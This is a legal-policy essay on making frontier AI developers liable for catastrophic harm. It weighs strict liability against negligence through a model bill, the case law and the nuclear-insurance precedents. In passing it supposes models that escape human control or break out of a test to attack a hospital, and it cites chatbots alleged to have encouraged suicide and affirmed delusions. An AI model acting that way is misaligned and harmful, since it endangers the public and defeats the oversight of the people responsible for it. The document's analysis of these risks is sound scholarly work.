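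Hospitals, app makers, resellers, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users are exempt too, unless they belong to the same corporate group as a developer and share its management. People can still sue them for negligence. The bill also voids any contract in which such a firm promises to cover the developer's liability. The Institute justifies this by saying that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that can do little to test the model. That argument is fair for a start-up that buys access on standard terms, but less convincing for a hospital chain that connects a model to its drug pumps against the developer's written advice. The developer would still owe the victims the full amount, and the bill gives it a right to contribution only from other developers.

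A special rule applies to a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. For five years after publication, the developer must pay for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by those weights or by a model built from them. The drafters presumably wanted to stop developers from disowning copies they no longer control. However, the bill's general rule has no time limit and does not require the harm to be foreseeable. If a court decided that the special rule replaced the general one, a company that published its weights would face less liability than one that kept its model on its own servers, and after five years it would owe nothing, even though published weights cannot be recalled.

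Another clause prevents a developer from arguing in its defence that its model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Ramakrishnan cites a similar 2025 California statute, which bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence but does not make them liable without fault.

The bill would also let a victim sue in a state that had adopted it if the model was available there, even if the disaster happened elsewhere. Congress could block such state laws. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, warned that federal proposals for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation could leave a regulatory vacuum.

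### What would a developer violate?

The bill's enforcement section allows people to sue if they suffer catastrophic harm "from a violation of §5". It also allows the state's attorney general to seek civil penalties of up to $5 million "per violation", with no cap if the harm involves critical infrastructure. But it's unclear what would count as a violation, because section 5 imposes strict liability without forbidding anything. It doesn't require developers to test their models or to keep dangerous ones off the market. Like the companies in Anchorage, a developer could have to pay without breaking any rule.

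The most sensible reading of "violation" is that a developer violates section 5 by causing a catastrophe. The word could also mean refusing to pay what section 5 requires, but then victims could not sue until a developer had refused to pay a debt that no court had yet established. It could even mean developing a frontier model at all, but a legislature that wanted to ban frontier models would not write a scheme for compensating their victims.

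A judge would still have to decide how many violations there were. A chemical leak that killed 100 people might count as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $5 million, or as 100, with a maximum of $500 million. If a model shut down a power grid, the penalty could be any amount.

On this reading, the state could also penalise a developer that had taken all reasonable care. Canadian judges created the due-diligence defence to avoid a similar result, but the bill has no such defence. The simplest fix would be to delete the penalties and let people sue for any harm that section 5 covers. If a legislature wants to keep the penalties, it should attach them to a duty that a developer can obey.

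### A flooded mine and a leaking tank car

The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models to be an "abnormally dangerous activity". The idea goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Contractors building a reservoir in Lancashire for a mill owner, John Rylands, found old mine shafts and failed to seal them, and in 1860 the water burst through into Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but the House of Lords made him pay because a person who collects something on his land that is likely to do damage if it escapes must keep it in at his own risk. The judges limited this rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

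American courts developed the idea further, and the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised their decisions in its Restatements of Torts. These are not statutes, but courts often follow them. Section 520 of the *Second Restatement* (1977) lists six factors for a court to weigh:

1. whether the activity carries a high risk of some harm
2. whether the harm is likely to be great
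3. whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk
4. whether the activity is uncommon
5. whether it is unsuitable for the place where it happens
6. whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Section 20 of the *Third Restatement* (2010) is narrower. It covers only activities that are not in common usage and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Courts applying it no longer weigh the activity's value to the community, so a developer could not escape liability by showing that its model does a lot of good.

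In an online discussion of his work, Weil repeated his view that training and deploying frontier models are clearly uncommon because they require so much computing power. He expected the argument to be about the size of the risk. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous capabilities will probably spread to many more developers, including foreign ones, and will then no longer be uncommon. The commentary to the *Third Restatement* treats electricity lines as common, even though a single company may run them, because they reach most homes. Frontier models might already count as common for a similar reason, since a great many people use them even though only a few companies train them.

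The requirement that everybody take reasonable care is also a problem, because a terrorist who uses a model to design a virus is not taking care. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to impose this kind of liability on people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case about a gun company, the Supreme Court of Oregon required the danger to come from the activity itself, not from misuse of the product. The doctrine therefore fits a model that breaks out of a test and attacks a hospital on its own better than it fits a model that a criminal misuses.

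Judge Richard Posner gave the best-known explanation of what the doctrine is for in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). A railway tank car had leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a yard near Chicago. The authorities evacuated nearby homes, and the railway that ran the yard sued the chemical's manufacturer for the clean-up, which cost almost a million dollars. Posner's court refused to hold the manufacturer strictly liable. The car had leaked because somebody was careless in maintaining or handling it, not because the chemical had eaten through the tank, and the threat of a negligence claim was enough to encourage better maintenance. Posner explained that strict liability is useful when care cannot prevent the accident, because it then gives a company a reason to move, change or reduce the activity.

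On Posner's approach, the case for strict liability depends on how much risk remains after a developer has been careful. If most disasters would come from skipped tests and unrepaired faults, negligence claims can deal with them. If most would come from behaviour that nobody knows how to predict, developers can reduce the risk only by releasing fewer models or releasing them later. Henson (2024) argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that strict liability suits AI because even its creators admit that they do not know what it can do. That uncertainty is worrying, but it does not show that the risk is high, and the *Third Restatement* requires a highly significant risk for strict liability.

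A legislature can ignore all this and declare the activity abnormally dangerous, as the ARCH Act does. The legislature would still need a reason to choose strict liability over negligence.

### Three deployments

One reason is fairness. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), which Ramakrishnan quotes, an English judge reasoned that the owner of a dangerous machine run for profit ought to pay for the damage it caused if it earned enough to cover it, and that the public would be better off without the machine if it did not. The findings in the Future of Life Institute's bill include a version of this argument, emphasising that a small number of companies profit from frontier AI.

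The argument is strong for bystanders, like the property owners near Anchorage or a family that loses its heating because a model shut down the power grid. It is weaker where the victim was a customer who benefited from the service, or where the developer gave the model away. Ramakrishnan thinks that fairness between the parties to a lawsuit is important, but that ordinary moral intuitions conflict about whether it favours strict liability. He adds that if the risk is a biological catastrophe, preventing it may matter more than fairness, so he concentrates on incentives.

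The economist Steven Shavell generalized the judge's remark about unprofitable machines into an argument about liability. Under negligence, a person who takes reasonable care owes nothing for accidents, so he has no financial reason to consider how much of a risky activity to do. Strict liability gives him that reason because he pays for every accident he causes.

Suppose a developer could deploy a model in three markets. Even with due care, each deployment carries an expected harm of $4 million, for example from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $4 billion accident. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

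| Deployment | Developer's gain | Expected harm to others | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −1 |

Under negligence, the careful developer pays for none of the harm and runs all three deployments. The gains are 19 and the harm is 12, so the net benefit to society is 7. Under strict liability, the developer would lose 1 on deployment C, so it drops that deployment. The gains fall to 16 and the harm to 8, so the net benefit rises to 8.

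Now suppose that deployment C also finds flaws in free software, a benefit worth 2 to people who never pay the developer. Deployment C is now worth 1 to society, and all three deployments together are worth 9. A negligence rule still lets the developer run all three. Strict liability still stops C, because the developer would pay 4 and collect only 3. Society then gets 8.

In this example, strict liability is the better rule if C's outside benefit is less than 1 and the worse rule if it is more. Weil argues that if AI's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to carry on and pay higher prices. That is true of benefits customers receive, but the dispute is about benefits to everybody else.

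Weil and Shavell both suggest subsidizing those benefits. If the government paid the developer 2 for running deployment C, strict liability would no longer stop the developer from running it. Ramakrishnan answers that the subsidy would have to be very precise. A general grant of 20 would make the developer richer, but the developer would still lose 1 by running C and so would drop it.

Ramakrishnan points out that, in practice, developers also decide how a model should answer particular questions, such as whether it should tell a stranger who might want to take an overdose the safe dose of a common medicine, or write code that is probably for a security test but could be for an attack. A developer that had to pay for every bad outcome would make the model refuse too often, and no legislature could set a separate subsidy for each kind of answer. He is surely right about everyday questions.

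The ARCH Act avoids much of this objection because a wrong answer about medicine usually harms one person. But the objection still applies when deaths are totaled over twelve months. Suppose a medical chatbot saves 5,000 lives in a year, but 150 other patients die because it gave them a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The developer would owe damages for the 150 deaths and get no credit for the lives saved. Legislators could avoid this by counting only deaths that come from a single event.

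### Can it be careless to release a model?

Negligence would also stop deployment C if a court could find that running it at all was careless, but Weil doubts that courts will do this. If a driver hits somebody with a large SUV, the court asks whether she was speeding or texting, not whether she needed such a big car or whether her trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects the same for AI. If a company runs all the usual safety tests and a criminal then gets around the safeguards and runs a huge scam, the company will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. More fundamentally, Weil worries that nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, so following the industry's best practice may not be enough.

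Ramakrishnan thinks this misdescribes the law. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to take. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid remarked that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Courts do not question the driver's choice of trip, because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving. Ramakrishnan does not think society similarly accepts a company releasing a model that it knows might do something terrible that nobody can predict.

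If he is right, negligence does better than strict liability in the example. A jury would find it careless to run deployment C when it was worth 3 and risked 4, but would allow it once the outside benefit raised its value to 5. This only works if the jury can estimate those figures. While it is fairly easy to see that nobody should take a certain drug, it is much harder to decide after a disaster whether a useful model was worth slightly more or less than its risk, especially if most of the evidence comes from the developer. Ramakrishnan better describes what the law allows courts to do, but Weil may still be right about how they will decide close cases.

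Ramakrishnan also says he found no AI company that had defended itself against a claim by arguing that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict. Companies have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after allegedly receiving encouragement from ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan's observation does not help his argument much, because Weil expects the reasonable-precautions defence to succeed.

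Weil also argues that a victim who proves that the developer skipped a test must still prove that the test would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody understands how the model works inside. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove that a test would have prevented the injury.

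### An inference from malfunction

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. If a barrel of flour falls from a warehouse window onto someone, a jury can infer that a person in the warehouse was careless, even if nobody saw what happened. He would allow the same inference when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide or confirming a psychotic man's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him.

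The victim's family could then put its case to a jury without hiring an expert to explain the developer's mistake. This would help because many people who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them, and Ramakrishnan supposes that many still own shares in them. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful, much as a Canadian company must prove due diligence.

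He suggests two ways to identify a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate civil wrong if a person did it. Or it could ask whether the model violated a clear expectation about safety. Neither test would cover a plausible diagnosis that turned out to be wrong, or his example of a model that teaches programming so well that a student learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. In that example, only the student did something wrong.

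### Misuse and the line around danger

That example is one of Ramakrishnan's main objections to strict liability. If developers had to pay for every misuse, they would be liable when a fraudster used a model to send e-mails more efficiently. Weil proposes a narrower rule, with strict liability only for harm that comes from the inherently dangerous nature of frontier AI, just as the owner of a tiger is liable when it bites.

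Ramakrishnan therefore considers a narrower rule, under which developers would be strictly liable only for harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design new viruses. He objects that nobody can say clearly where such capabilities begin. A model that can attack a power grid by itself would count, but it is unclear whether a model that finds flaws in complicated software would, or one that finds flaws in simple software. He thinks a court could decide only by asking how much risk each ability creates and how good the reasons for releasing it are, which is what negligence already requires.

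The bill can work despite this vagueness. Britain's weight limits for unlicensed explosives are somewhat arbitrary too. Ramakrishnan's stronger point is that the right place to draw the line will change. Once many models can attack computers, publishing one more may help defenders more than attackers, and its developer should not be held strictly liable for harm, as the owner of an escaped tiger would be.

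The ARCH Act largely avoids the problem by relying on harm that has already occurred as evidence of what a model can do. If a model has shut down a power grid, for example, it was evidently capable of doing so. The drawback is that the bill also covers harm unrelated to what makes frontier AI abnormally dangerous, such as the 150 mistaken diagnoses.

The common law limits strict liability to the kinds of harm that make an activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mother minks on a nearby fur farm so badly that they killed their young. The Supreme Court of Washington refused to apply strict liability because people fear blasting for its flying rocks and shock waves, not for its effect on minks. The ARCH Act refers to the common law when it declares frontier AI abnormally dangerous, so a court might apply the same limit. But the Act also makes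 developers liable for "all catastrophic harm", which suggests that the limit does not apply. The bill would be better if it included the limit explicitly, applying strict liability to cyberattacks, weapons and models that escape human control, and negligence to mistaken advice.

The bill should also specify who pays when a stolen model causes harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it to cause a blackout, the bill's general rule appears to make the developer pay, however good its security was. Under a negligence rule, the developer would pay only if its security was inadequate. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Supreme Court of Florida recognised a duty to guard anthrax against thieves. For theft by a hostile state, negligence seems fairer than the bill's rule, though it leaves victims with nothing when the developer's security was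 good.

### Defective products

Some lawyers think no single rule will suit every kind of AI harm. According to Ramakrishnan's summary, Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, propose product liability or strict liability for some harms, negligence for others, and no liability for the rest. They also ask to what extent insurance will be available, since that affects how much liability it is reasonable to impose.

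In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) had earlier argued for product liability, which lets people recover damages if a defective product injures them. Sharkey recommends it because it focuses on defects in the AI product itself. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, takes this approach and would create a federal right to sue AI developers on product-liability principles. It is related to the ARCH Act but would help different people. The parents of a single child harmed by a chatbot could bring a product-liability claim, but the ARCH Act would not help them unless the developer's models had also harmed a great many other people.

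Much of product liability is not strict, though lawyers often call it that. It is strict for manufacturing defects, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. A flaw in an AI model is usually present in every copy, so it is more like a design defect. *How Should AI Liability Work* explains that the test for design defects in the 1998 Restatement on product liability compares a design's risks with its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. A developer might therefore still have to argue about whether its precautions were reasonable.

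Ramakrishnan is open to a strict form of product liability for models that malfunction badly, but he warns that it would leave gaps. It applies only when a company sells or distributes a product. If a thief steals a model from a developer's servers, the developer has not distributed it. The same may be true if the developer publishes the weights for no commercial purpose or uses the model only internally. Courts also have not settled whether software is a product, although a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The ARCH Act avoids these gaps because it covers development and training as well as release.

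### What a developer would rather not know

Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating their models applies to every form of liability. A jury may even add punitive damages if test results show that the company knew of a danger. Makers of drugs and cars are also tempted not to investigate their products, but he notes that regulators often require companies in other dangerous industries to test their products and report the results.

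Supporters of strict liability can answer that if fault does not matter, evidence of fault cannot hurt the company. Ramakrishnan accepts this only in part. Punitive damages would still depend on how badly the company behaved, and angry jurors may award more for pain and suffering. Evidence that the company caused the harm would also become more damaging, because the victim would need to prove little else.

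A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can record what customers do, and after an attack those records may show that its model was responsible. If it publishes the model's weights instead, attackers can run the model on their own machines and leave no such record. Strict liability therefore gives the developer a reason to publish, even though publishing is riskier. Negligence gives it the same reason, but there the developer must also worry that a jury will find publishing careless. The ARCH Act's five-year rule does not solve this, because it makes a developer liable for its published weights but does not help a victim prove whose weights the attacker used.

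Negligence claims can also uncover information about a developer's conduct. Raine's parents alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into a week, and that its chief executive had overruled employees who wanted more time. Lawyers who did not need to prove fault would have less reason to look for evidence of such conduct, though the possibility of punitive damages would still give them some.

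Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could directly punish developers for ignorance of risks. A developer that wrongfully injured someone would pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. It would also pay more if it had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors might have to pay with their own money.

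The ARCH Act's civil penalties would be much easier to defend if the Act required developers to report dangerous test results and serious accidents, and fined them up to $5 million for each one they concealed. Everyone would then know what counted as a violation, and a careful developer could avoid committing one.

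## Nuclear power and hazardous waste

Making a developer pay for a catastrophe, as the ARCH Act would, deters it only up to the amount it can pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if the damages a court would award exceed its assets. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a company may take too little care, and may also enter a dangerous business it would have avoided if it had to pay in full. One of Shavell's examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

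Legislators have designed nuclear liability law around this problem since the 1950s. American hazardous-waste law relies more on strict liability, and economists have studied how companies responded to it.

### A developer with $5 billion to lose

Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem using the example of an AI developer that has $5 billion in assets and a model that could do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. The table gives his figures for the cost and risk of each, and the resulting expected losses. Dollar amounts are in millions.

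| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | Expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | 2,000 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 1,000 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the developer adopts the basic regime, which costs $10 million and cuts the developer's expected loss by $50 million. It stops there because the advanced regime would cost another $40 million and save it only $25 million. The comprehensive regime would cost $150 million more than the advanced one and save the developer only another $20 million. Yet the advanced regime would spare society a further $1 billion of expected harm, and the comprehensive regime another $800 million.

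Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better here. Under strict liability, extra precautions only make it less likely that the developer will have to pay. Under negligence, they may also free it from liability altogether, which matters a lot to a company facing ruin. He adds that under negligence, but not under strict liability, the company's lawyers can tell its managers that following best practice offers some protection from insolvency. Shavell's model partly supports him, since firms within a certain range of wealth take proper care under negligence but not under strict liability.

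Whether Ramakrishnan's developer falls within that range depends on what the court considers reasonable. A court that weighed costs against benefits would require the comprehensive regime, since the last $150 million of spending prevents $800 million of expected harm. But complying would cost the developer $200 million. If it instead bought the basic regime and accepted liability, it would spend $10 million and expect to lose $50 million, for a total of $60 million, so it would choose to be negligent. No rule that puts only the developer's assets at risk could give it a financial reason to spend $200 million, because its expected loss without any precautions is only $100 million.

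If the court required only the advanced regime, the developer would compare $50 million with $60 million and comply, so a lower standard would produce more safety. Ganuza and Gomez (2004), in *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability*, prove a general version of this result and conclude that a court should require the ideal level of care or the most care that the firm's wealth can induce, whichever is lower. This rule would be awkward to apply to AI, because courts would have to expect less care from poorer companies, and a developer could lower its own standard by moving its assets elsewhere.

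The developer also has to predict what the jury will decide. Suppose a jury would certainly find the basic regime careless, but might accept the advanced one even after hearing about $200 billion of damage. The developer would buy the advanced regime only if it thought the jury was at least 60 per cent likely to accept it.

Both rules work better on richer developers. With these figures, strict liability would make a developer buy the comprehensive regime if it had more than $37.5 billion to lose, and a negligence rule requiring it would do so above $30 billion. The thresholds are fairly close, and some frontier developers belong to companies worth far more than either.

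Even those companies could not pay for a large enough disaster. Ramakrishnan also imagines a developer choosing between a release with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable one with the same chance of causing $5 trillion. If its assets are below $1 trillion, strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Negligence liability does, if a jury would distinguish between the two releases.

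Shavell's model treats care as effort rather than spending. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite ranking when care costs money, with more care under strict liability than under negligence. A court cannot take money that a firm has already spent on precautions, so precautions effectively cost less for a firm that may go bankrupt. In Ramakrishnan's example, bankruptcy is unlikely, so the saving is well under $1 million and too small to make strict liability work.

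### Insuring the whole loss

Compulsory insurance is the obvious remedy. An insurer that covered the full $200 billion and could check the developer's precautions would charge at least $2 billion under the basic regime, but could charge $200 million under the comprehensive one. The developer would then spend the extra money on safety. If the premium still exceeded the model's value, the developer would not release it.

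The developer is unlikely to buy this insurance voluntarily. Of the $200 billion of cover, $195 billion would pay for damages that the developer could never have paid itself, so 97.5 per cent of the premium would bring it no benefit. In Shavell's model, a firm that does not mind risk buys no cover, and a cautious one buys none if its assets are small enough.

Compulsory insurance can also make developers less careful. If the insurer cannot observe how much care a developer takes, it must charge the same premium regardless, and a fully insured developer then has no financial reason to take care. Shavell notes that insurers can check equipment more easily than behaviour. At a nuclear plant, for example, an insurer can see whether a safety device is in place but may not know how well the utility trains its operators.

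A legislature could instead admit only companies with enough money to pay for the worst accident. Shavell objects that this would exclude too many. A chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage, but the probability could be so low that the expected loss is only $100,000. A company that could easily afford that amount should not have to have millions in assets. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), he compares the two remedies again and warns that either can keep firms with few assets out of the activity.

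The more basic difficulty is that nobody sells enough insurance for nuclear accidents or AI catastrophes. A private insurer will provide at most $500 million for an American nuclear site.

### How nuclear law shares the loss

Nuclear law starts by requiring a licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues in the United States. A licence can require precautions that the threat of bankruptcy would never lead a company to take. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that an optional licensing route, approved by the NRC in March 2026, makes applicants' estimates of the probabilities of different accidents central to safety, emergency and security planning.

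Two international treaties govern compensation in many other countries. Western European governments drew up the Paris Convention in 1960, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to countries worldwide. Both make the operator of a nuclear plant pay for an accident even if nobody proves it was at fault. They also channel liability to the operator, so victims cannot sue a supplier whose faulty valve caused the accident. Victims lose a possible source of money, but they do not have to work out which of hundreds of suppliers made the mistake, and the suppliers do not each have to insure against the same disaster.

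In return, the treaties allow governments to cap what the operator owes. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights* explains that operators generally insure themselves up to the cap and the state accepts responsibility above it. Under the revised Paris Convention, the operator's liability must be at least €700 million, and public funds bring the total available to €1.5 billion, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021). Governments adopted these revisions in 2004, but they took effect only in 2022. The Vienna Convention, as amended in 1997, sets a minimum of 300 million special drawing rights (an international currency unit), or roughly $400 million.

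The United States reaches a similar result through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act requires operators to waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, called an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so they must pay even if they were careful. After a smaller accident, victims may still have to prove negligence under state law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the waiver did not help people who lived nearby.

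The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains who would pay for a large accident:

1. The operator's private insurance pays the first $500 million. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million a year, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.
2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the industry's pool then contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. This raises about $15 billion.
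3. A 5 per cent surcharge on those contributions can bring the total to about $16.3 billion, which is the cap.
4. Congress decides whether victims receive anything more. The Act does not specify where the money would come from.

Owners need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full contribution would take almost seven years. The NRC can bring newly licensed reactors into this system until December 31, 2065.

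Reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts of electricity do not join the pool, and the total liability for an accident at one of them is only $560 million. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Six would generate 462 megawatts together, but the plant would not contribute to the pool because each reactor is below the threshold.

No accident has yet required payments from the pool. Three Mile Island led to the largest payments so far, about $71 million including litigation costs, and private insurance covered all of it. Insurance adjusters advanced money for living expenses to families who had evacuated, long before any court could have decided who was at fault.

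A worse accident could exhaust the money available for compensation. Three reactors released radiation at Fukushima in 2011, and the damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Japan did not cap its operators' liability, but the company that ran Fukushima could not pay for everything, and the government had to help. Abolishing the American cap would therefore let victims claim the operator's other assets, but it would not guarantee full compensation.

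### Is the cap a subsidy?

People who lived near two nuclear plants under construction in the Carolinas challenged the cap in court. The cap was then $560 million. According to the opinion on Leagle, the owners of 63 reactors would have paid $315 million, private insurance $140 million and the federal government $105 million. A trial judge agreed with the residents in 1977. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977) summarises his view that the Act allowed the destruction of property without compensation and irrationally placed the cost of accidents on a few citizens.

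The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). It held that the cap was a rational way to encourage private companies to develop nuclear energy. It also reasoned that victims received something in exchange, because the Act guaranteed them a fund, made operators waive their defences and committed Congress to consider further help. A cap on AI developers' liability would probably survive a similar challenge, especially if victims received a comparable fund.

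The Court had accepted that the residents could sue partly because Duke Power would probably not have finished the plants without the Act. The cap had therefore increased the amount of nuclear power, as well as changing who would pay for an accident. Critics call the cap a subsidy, since the industry avoids the cost of insuring the worst accidents.

Estimates of the subsidy from the Price-Anderson liability limit vary widely. Dubin and Rothwell's *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990) put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) put it at about $600,000. The true value depends on the probability of a major accident, and too few have occurred to measure that probability. If such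 accidents left an average of $100 billion uncompensated, a yearly chance of one in 10,000 would make the subsidy $10 million a year per reactor, and one in 100,000 would make it $1 million.

The pool does little to reward a careful operator, because the owners of the best-run and worst-run reactors owe the same contribution after an accident. But it does give owners a reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. Joseph Rees described this arrangement in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). It is hard to know how much the pool improved safety, because operators also feared losing their own reactors and the NRC had tightened its rules.

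Where the government bears the whole loss, American law relies on penalties instead. The Department of Energy pays up to $16.6 billion for accidents caused by the contractors that run its nuclear sites, but it can fine contractors for safety violations. Employees who break the rules "knowingly and willfully" can face criminal penalties.

### Strict liability and toxic waste

The nuclear industry has had too few serious accidents to show whether strict liability makes companies safer. Hazardous waste provides more evidence. The American Superfund law of 1980 makes companies pay to clean up contaminated sites regardless of fault, and many states passed their own versions.

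Companies can respond to strict liability by being more careful, or by putting the dangerous work in a separate firm with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins looked for the second response in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). They compared growth in the number of small firms across American industries between 1967 and 1980, using workers' exposure to carcinogens to measure how hazardous each industry was. The number of small firms grew faster in the more hazardous industries. The study estimated that liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by roughly 20 per cent. Other changes in those industries may explain part of this large effect. The study also counted firms rather than accidents, so it cannot show whether the work became more dangerous after it moved.

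In *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002), Alberini and Austin compared toxic spills across states that had adopted strict liability for hazardous waste at different times or not at all. They allowed for the possibility that states with worse pollution were more likely to adopt strict liability, which could make the rule look harmful when it was not. They found no simple reduction in spills. Their results suggested that under strict liability, riskier production had shifted towards smaller firms, whose limited assets partly protected them from liability. They inferred this shift from patterns in the spills and did not track individual companies.

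The clearest evidence concerns parent companies. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. The decision changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others, because some federal appeals courts had been much tougher on parents. Akey and Appel used this difference in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) to compare factories before and after the decision. Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the others. These subsidiaries invested less in equipment to reduce pollution and did not seem to produce more goods.

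This is good evidence that companies respond to what they stand to lose, but weaker evidence about how they respond to the risk of catastrophe. Factories pollute every year, and managers can easily see how much they save by cutting back on filters. A developer may respond differently to the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

There is also some evidence that compulsory insurance helps. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post a bond or other financial guarantee. Small producers' environmental records improved, and most of the production they gave up went to larger firms with better records.

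Basing insurance prices on risk can also reduce accidents. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, compared underground fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois. Michigan had closed a public fund that charged owners regardless of risk, so they had to buy private insurance priced according to the condition of their tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20 per cent relative to Illinois, which kept its fund. An AI pool that charged every developer the same amount would lose this incentive to reduce risk.

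A frontier developer could try to avoid liability as the chemical companies did, by transferring a risky model to a subsidiary with few assets. A legislature could prevent this by making the parent liable as well. Extending liability to all the developer's lenders would be less wise. Ganuza and Gomez describe research by Pitchford, who showed that lenders would raise their interest rates to cover the risk. The borrower would then keep less of its profit if nothing went wrong, and so have less reason to prevent an accident.

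### Insurers and AI

Insurers became warier of AI in 2025. In November, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to almost any use of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for much of the American industry, made exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026.

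Other insurers saw a new market. In 2025 Armilla began selling insurance, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, against losses caused by faulty AI tools. OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though it had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Even the full $300 million would pay for only 0.15 per cent of the $200 billion catastrophe in Ramakrishnan's example.

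Insurers worry most about thousands of claims arriving together. They can usually absorb one large loss, but a fault in a popular model could injure all of its customers on the same day. The closest precedent for excluding AI from coverage is the exclusion of nuclear accidents from all American property and liability policies. But people near a reactor can claim from the Price-Anderson fund, while a business whose policy excludes AI may have no other source of compensation.

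### A Price-Anderson Act for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes adapting the nuclear liability system to AI. Frontier developers alone would be liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. They would be liable without proof of fault, but only up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation, as they did in the nuclear industry.

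An AI pool would have fewer members to share the loss. To raise $15 billion from five developers, it would have to charge each $3 billion, about 19 times what a reactor's owner owes. Power companies often serve different regions, so they lose little by sharing safety advice. AI developers compete for the same customers and might refuse to let rivals inspect their models. An independent insurer could inspect the models instead, but it would first need to know which tests predict a catastrophe.

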